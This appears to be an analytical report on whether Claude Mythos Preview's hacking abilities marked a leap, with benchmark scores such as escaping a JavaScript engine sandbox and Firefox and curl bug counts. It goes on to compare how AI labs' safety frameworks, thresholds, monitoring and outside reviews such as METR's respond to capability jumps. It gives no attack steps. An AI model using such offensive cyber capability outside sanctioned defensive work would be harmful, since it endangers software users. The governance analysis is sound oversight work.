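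Scores on the newer tests are further from the maximum. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws, with some common protections switched off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The designers told Epoch that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in this way, so Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable flaws and Opus 4.6 on about 3%.

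ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives credit for 16 separate abilities on the way to a complete exploit, so it can show whether the jump still appears when partial progress is counted. All the models could trigger the flaws, and Claude models since Opus 4.6 had made some progress towards using them. Only Mythos Preview reliably escaped the engine's sandbox, which it did for more than half the flaws. The partial scores show that progress began with earlier models, but Mythos Preview is still well ahead.

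These tests warrant caution. Anthropic supported the development of both and ran its own models on them, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results. Anthropic itself developed SCONE-bench, the smart contract test that also contributed to the jump on Epoch's index. Epoch also included CyScenarioBench after its maker confirmed that the laboratories' scores were comparable, but Anthropic's footnote for Mythos 5.2 gives reason to doubt that they are.

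Memorisation is another possible problem, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym use flaws that developers have already patched. Anthropic addressed this in June by using flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after its models' knowledge cutoff. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model turned newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview also carried out an attack that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, had discussed in private and dismissed as too complex. This suggests more than recall, because there was no public description of the attack to copy.

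Epoch's figure of seven months is the better estimate of how far ahead of the trend the April version was in building exploits. The May estimate was reasonable given the evidence its author had, most of which came from a weaker version or older tests. But Epoch's interval is wide, and the lead could be anywhere from about three months to a year.

### Did it find more flaws?

No unsaturated benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code, so the evidence comes from counts of flaws people have found. Epoch counted the high-severity and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

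The timing fits Mythos Preview's arrival, but also a surge in spending. Anthropic's Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI began a similar effort called Daybreak. A company will also find more flaws if it searches several times as much code with an old model.

The catalogue is an imprecise measure too. Entries appear some time after discovery, and one entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla used three entries for 316 bugs it had found internally in Firefox 150.

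#### Firefox

In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla reports fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an early version of the model found those 271 bugs and that earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes.

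In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic pointed out that 271 vulnerabilities is more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla attributes the increase to both more capable models and much better software for directing them. It built that software after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent in February, then ran many copies of a model in parallel, each searching one file. Even with Opus 4.6, Mozilla used the new setup to find what it called "an impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

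The two searches in the tenfold comparison therefore differed in the model, the software around it and the scale of the search. But Mozilla says newer models improved every stage of its process, from finding bugs to explaining them, so at least some of the gain is due to Mythos Preview. Mozilla could estimate how much by running Opus 4.6 through the same process on the code as it stood before the fixes.

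The bugs were not a new kind, either. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. That supports Anthropic's claim that the model rivals skilled people, but it is weak evidence that Mythos was far more capable than older models.

#### curl

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations, had a very different experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes a single scan in May that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. The other four were three false alarms and an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty non-security bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

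Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than other AI tools. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, including about a dozen or more vulnerabilities. The comparison is therefore unfair to Mythos Preview, which searched the code after those bugs had been fixed. Stenberg acknowledged that easier bugs are found first and that the model might do better elsewhere.

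Epoch inferred that earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries complicate that explanation. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan uncovered 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium severity. One had been in the code for 25 years. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 before curl's October release, including one serious enough to bring the release forward.

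So curl still had many flaws in May that one scan by Mythos Preview had missed. A longer search might have found more, as Mozilla's did. The curl result can't show how the model compares with others given equal effort.

#### Other users

Other reports are mostly favourable and just as hard to compare. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and judged its false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was using OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security startup, says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

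Anthropic's largest sample comes from more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws there that it rated high-severity or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real, a good result for automated bug reports, but that the model had overrated many of them. Reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the 1,752 as high-severity or critical. Agreement had been higher in April, when Anthropic reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

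Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found this suspicious, criticised Anthropic for withholding details, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The number of patches was low because many developers were overloaded and the usual 90-day period for fixes had not ended. Schneier's complaint about the missing details is stronger. Anthropic had good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, but it could have published a comparison with an older model on equal budgets without revealing those flaws.

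### What people decided on the strength of the claim

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It monitored their use but didn't block suspicious requests, because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on June 2, after consultations that included the US government. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

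The restriction was supposed to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 made that estimate look far too long. Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 about four months of progress behind the April version, so the forecast was less wrong than it first appeared. But GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench in September, five months after the announcement, so even the low end of Anthropic's range was probably slightly too long.

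Sceptics also noted that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release, but that doesn't show that an open release of Mythos Preview would have been safe. OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. GPT-5.5 was also weaker at building exploits than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners were using.

#### Did the safety framework require it?

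Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking results, not because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), required it to. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic assesses the dangers that the policy covers, such as biological weapons and automated research, in one section of the card and hacking in another.

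The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline, and the launch post does say that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The dispute is about when Anthropic had to publish the discussion, not whether it could sell the model.

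#### Governments and banks

Official responses were more cautious than the headlines. AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs, and referred them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which later published guidance on using AI to find vulnerabilities. This advice would have been sensible whether Mythos Preview was one month ahead of trend or seven; a larger jump mainly meant that organisations had less time to follow it. In the United States, Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with officials.

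JPMorganChase joined Glasswing without endorsing the claim of a leap. In a statement Anthropic published with the launch, the bank's security chief, Pat Opet, called the project an opportunity to evaluate AI tools for defence and promised a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding what to do next. Anthropic later reported that the model had helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The case shows that the model was useful to a bank, but it isn't evidence for either part of the April claim, because the fraud involved a hacked email account and fake phone calls.

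### A verdict on each part

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in building exploits. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's tests and on harder ones that outsiders designed. It was probably several months ahead of the trend, though the exact distance is uncertain. Nobody has shown that the model can defeat an alert, well-defended organisation. Exploit-building was also the ability that worried Anthropic most, so its decision to restrict the model rested on the better-supported part of its claim.

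The claim of a leap in finding flaws remains unproven. Mythos Preview was very good at finding them, probably better than Opus 4.6, and most users saw few false alarms in its reports. But older models were already good at this, and the huge totals reflect more money, better software and more searching as well as a new model. Anthropic could settle much of the question by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code, software and budget, and publishing how many real flaws each finds.

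## Find out what a jump obliges a laboratory to do

The best-supported jump of 2026 was in Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. It obliged Anthropic to do very little, because the company's safety framework has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher one, which requires stronger safeguards. A company's obligations after a jump therefore depend on its framework as much as on the size of the jump.

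Frameworks use three kinds of rule to set what a company must do as its models improve. Evaluation triggers determine when the company has to test a model or publish an analysis of it. Capability thresholds require protections once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Some frameworks also have thresholds for the speed of research, which apply when progress becomes fast enough to be dangerous. The size of an improvement doesn't by itself determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold, because that also depends on how capable the model was before.

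### When a company must test a new model

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the company to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute expresses all improvement as if it came from extra computing power. If a better training method makes a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computation, effective compute has risen fourfold.

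To leave a safety margin, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would narrowly avoid the warning in one round of tests, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the danger level by a factor of 1.5. If the warning came before the required protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training.

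In October 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but extended the three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic (2026) gives the reasons on the policy's update page. One round of tests had finished three days late because staff wanted to do them properly. The tests in one area had never been designed to establish the margin, and Anthropic couldn't predict with confidence how much further training would add to a model's abilities.

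Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold rise in effective compute on tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment.

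Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It replaces the multiple with a judgement by Anthropic, and that judgement triggers a publication instead of a round of tests. Anthropic must now publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic doesn't define the phrase. For models used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish once it determines that one could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from sabotage by the AI. It also publishes a full risk report every three to six months, whether or not there has been a jump.

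OpenAI relies less on comparisons. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release externally. The size of the gain matters only in less obvious cases. The framework covers an agent used inside the company if it is "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", and a minor update if its abilities rise unexpectedly.

In 2024, Google DeepMind also used a multiple, aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, it assesses each new frontier model before the first external release. It reassesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and leaves "meaningful" and "materially" to judgement.

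### Thresholds for what a model can do

Anthropic's first weapons threshold applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold applies to AI that could replace the few specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way for a model to reach Critical is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development if the model is Critical.

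Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

A jump can create work even if the model doesn't cross any of these lines. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual kinds of evidence. The simplest is a comparison with a model that the company has already judged safe. If the new model does no better on biology tests, the earlier conclusion still holds. After a jump, the company can't use this argument, so it has to check whether the model removes an obstacle that experts think is holding attackers back, such as a lack of laboratory skill. If no such obstacle is left, the company may have to simulate much of an attack, with some novices using the model and others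 working without it.

### Thresholds for how fast research moves

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. In that case, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

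Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one, and doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to do that. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double the pace, it would rise 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. A single unusually good model therefore can't raise the normal rate for later ones.

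Crossing this threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its strongest duty is to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

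OpenAI's self-improvement category reaches High when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if OpenAI has a superhuman AI researcher, or if AI produces a "generational" improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is getting from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

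The gain in that example, from o1 to o3, was 4.4 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Repeated every four weeks, it would add about 57 points a year, roughly four times the recent frontier pace of 14. But OpenAI doesn't name an index, and 2024 is an awkward baseline because reasoning models arrived that September. Five times the older trend for models without reasoning training would be only 30 points a year.

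*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the threshold for leaving "generational improvement" and "several months" undefined. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon exceeds two months. This threshold would be clearer, and OpenAI would not do the measuring. However, two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, and nobody has reliably tested models on tasks nearly that long.

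Google DeepMind has a similar threshold, for AI that has sped up progress substantially beyond its historical rate. This wording avoids a dispute about whether the right multiple is two or five, but it gives outsiders no number to check.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information.

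OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, receives the test results. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the decision also involves "holistic judgment". The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind also leaves these decisions to its own governance bodies.

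Launch language has no formal role in any of the three frameworks. Anthropic could call a model a leap in its launch post and still determine that it was not "significantly more capable" under the RSP. Readers can hold the company to both statements.

### One model under each rule

Suppose a company releases a model two months after its previous one, which was exactly on trend and had a full assessment. The new model is five months ahead of trend, so it represents seven months of ordinary progress, about the same as the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, seven months of progress multiplies it by 9^(7/12), or about 3.6.

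| Rule | How the model compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: fourfold effective compute, or three months | 3.6 times, two months | No new tests yet, but due within a month |
| Anthropic, 2025: fourfold effective compute, or six months | 3.6 times, two months | No full assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer orders one |
| Anthropic, 2026: "significantly more capable" | No number to compare | Probably a published risk analysis |
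| OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025: new frontier model for external release | Included whatever the gain | Assessment before release |
| A capability threshold that the trend would reach in 3 months | Two months past it | Protections required now |
| A capability threshold that the trend would reach in 12 months | Seven months short of it | No new protections yet |
| Anthropic: double the normal pace | 17 months of progress in the past year, or 1.4 times | Not met by this model alone |
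| OpenAI: five times the 2024 pace for several months | 3.5 times the current pace for two months | Not met |

This model falls just short of the fourfold increase that would require a new full assessment, even though its jump would be the largest in years. Whether a new assessment is required depends on the baseline as well as the size of the jump. If the last full assessment had been of a model released two months earlier, the increase would have been about 5.2 times, enough to require a new one.

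With a capability threshold, the jump mostly leaves the company less time to prepare its protections. If it planned to have them ready in twelve months, it now has seven, assuming progress returns to its old rate.

Whether progress crosses a speed threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. The pace was 3.5 times normal over the last two months, 1.4 times over a year and 1.2 times over two years. Anthropic defines a doubling over a year, so one good release isn't enough to establish it. But the company may also act on the progress it expects, and the same release could persuade it that a doubling was coming.

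### How the rules can fail

#### A series of small releases

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a company that releases a model every two months increases it by a factor of only about 1.4 with each release. No single release would look like a jump, but the models at the beginning and end of the year would be very different.

Anthropic's 2025 rule dealt with this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains added up. The 2026 rule is weaker, because a model counts as already analysed if Anthropic has discussed the relevant risks in the model's system card. Each new system card can therefore raise the baseline, and a long series of modest releases might never include one that was "significantly more capable". Regular risk reports reduce this problem, since Anthropic has to examine all its released models at least every six months. OpenAI avoids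 the problem for major releases by testing them all under its framework.

#### Tests that can't rule anything out

Safety tests often work by showing what a model can't do. Suppose a model tries 20 independent tasks, each a little easier than a dangerous one, and fails them all. A tester can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 14%, and presumably it would do no better on the dangerous one. If a later model passes all 20, the tester knows that it can do the easier tasks but has learned almost nothing about whether it can do the dangerous one. The test is then saturated and can no longer show that the model is safe.

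This happened to Anthropic's test for automated research. Under the 2025 policy, the company could rule out its research thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. By February 2026, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Anthropic still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, partly because 16 of its own researchers said so in a survey. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

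Staff who work with a model every day may learn more about its weaknesses than a benchmark would reveal. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 people are a small sample. Harder tests would help, but they are expensive to calibrate, and models might saturate them soon after they were finished.

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The 2026 policy has no equivalent rule for automated research, where the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is. Anthropic instead promises to explain the risks and its protections in risk reports. These explanations are useful when a capability is hard to measure, but failing to rule one out no longer has an automatic consequence.

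#### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Two weeks after its difficult decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The nearest equivalent is a much higher threshold, the ability to replace the entire research staff. One of the main reasons for the old threshold was the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, which the company now deals with in a separate category.

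Anthropic then revised the speed threshold twice. In February, the threshold was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On April 2, Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Five days later it announced Mythos Preview, and its technical staff estimated that the model had made them about four times as productive. If the threshold had referred to productivity, that estimate alone would have put Anthropic past it.

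Anthropic wrote on its update page that the April changes did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both revisions removed a possible way of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

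There were good reasons for some of these revisions. The arrival of reasoning models could by itself make progress look almost twice as fast as in 2018–2024, and it had little to do with AI automating research. Productivity is also a poor measure of progress when computing power is scarce. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the July version, so the revisions did not keep it below the threshold for long. Still, the people who propose changes to the policy also apply it, so a reader should check any claim to be below a threshold against the previous wording as well. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing old versions and marked-up comparisons.

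#### Declarations made as a precaution

A company can also declare, before it has firm evidence, that a model may have reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Similarly, OpenAI announced in 2026, based on test results and expert opinion, that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. After further tests, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

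Anthropic based its November declaration about research speed on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

Acting early is sensible when being wrong could be disastrous. But "cannot rule out" is weaker evidence of a jump than "has shown", and news reports can easily blur the two. A precautionary declaration may reflect the limits of the tests more than the model's capabilities. A company might also benefit from the attention, although the protections require extra resources. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

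By August, when Astra was close to the Critical level, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which in May it had called the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Since OpenAI writes the specification, it largely controls how long the halt lasts.

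### Why developers want room for judgement

Developers argue that fixed rules go out of date too quickly. When Anthropic gave up its prespecified tests in 2024, it said they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. OpenAI points out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. A fixed pass mark could therefore give false reassurance.

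These are strong arguments against relying on a single score. The fourfold trigger also shows that some progress is hard to convert into a number. Effective compute was meant to summarise all progress, but Anthropic had no good way to include improvements from fine-tuning, so it counted months for those instead.

Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the least careful would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the 2026 rewrite, an insider expects some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Judgement can also lead a company to do more than its rules require. The RSP now states explicitly that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should. Eadicicco (2026) reported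 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than promises that a company won't keep. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Judgement is easier to trust when the company states the question in advance and lets an outsider see the evidence. A company could also keep a numerical trigger for testing and use judgement only to interpret the results. That would preserve most of the flexibility and make a jump harder to overlook.

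### New and changed models in law

The law mostly requires companies to assess and disclose risks when they release a model, however large the jump. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter assess their most advanced models before release and run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set amount of time or compute. They must update their reports if a material change in capabilities undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. They can do less for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, but may lose that exemption after a jump. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It sets no number for "substantially". New York's RAISE Act, which legislators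 amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU code and the California law. It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework but overlaps with it.

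## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold for research sped up by AI. In February it had called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low, and in August it had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its work. Its models improved a great deal in those nine months, and Anthropic also revised the threshold. By the autumn, METR had seen evidence that no one else outside the company could check.

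### What has to double

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the July version of the threshold as a doubling of Anthropic's fastest earlier pace, plausibly due to AI.

"Twice as fast" can mean twice the company's past pace, or twice the pace it would manage today without AI. Suppose the score of a company's best model used to rise 15 points a year on some index, now rises 30, and would rise 20 without AI. The company's pace is twice what it was, but only 1.5 times what it would be without AI. Suppose another company has run out of easy ideas and would gain only 7 points a year without AI, but with AI still gains 15, as it did before. AI roughly doubles that company's pace, but only enough to keep it at its past level.

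Neither company would meet Anthropic's threshold, because the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires double the past pace or double the pace without AI, whichever is faster. In July, Anthropic explicitly ruled out the second company's case.

### The February risk report

In its February report, Anthropic considered a more distant danger, that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. It argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model. METR reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion.

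Much of the criticism was about a survey of staff who used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", but that error matters less than the small sample. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a job, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level.

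METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced researchers. An employee who gets twice as much done with Opus 4.6 could still truthfully answer that it can't do a researcher's job.

Outsiders had little other evidence to examine. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

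METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, but by then it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it became available only after release. Such evidence can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't exist for models kept inside the company. METR asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning measures that would show a change early.

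### Asking staff how much faster they are

In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. He considers this very unlikely.

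Staff may have been thinking of a narrower question, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they give to AI. The two answers can differ widely. If coding is half of someone's job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the reported gains from AI tools varied widely with the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of the work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the survey asked. METR had expected gains in speed to overstate gains in value. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.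 METR saw tentative reasons to doubt that even these gains were as large as reported.

Anthropic also published a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole. In every economic model he used, the gain from coding agents alone was more than twofold. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption for code written mostly by AI. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

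By the conversions that Anthropic and Greenblatt used in April, even a true doubling of researchers' output would make Anthropic's progress only about 1.1 or 1.3 times as fast, well short of the threshold. The surveys and code counts are evidence that AI helps, but the effect of productivity on progress is too uncertain for them to show whether AI has at least doubled the company's rate of progress.

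### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

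METR received a private version that was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in this version pointed to a 1.97-fold acceleration, and thought it would have been more informative to describe that as about two than as below two.

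METR was right about that. It later made its own estimate of Anthropic's pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the August estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain, there was an almost even chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate leaned high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to justify a flat "not yet". Although the public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, it was misleading about how close the company was to its threshold.

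The evidence was also old by the time outsiders heard of it. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report described the situation on July 15, a month before publication, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, had not requested one. METR did review the section on automated research as part of its wider work at the company, and on November 5 it published its finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. That was almost four months after the date the finding described, or more than seven months of ordinary progress if research was moving at double the normal pace.

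### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's first, brief review of the autumn's models covered Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and a test of conceptual argument. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before both published it.

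The larger investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. The data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each, headcount, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

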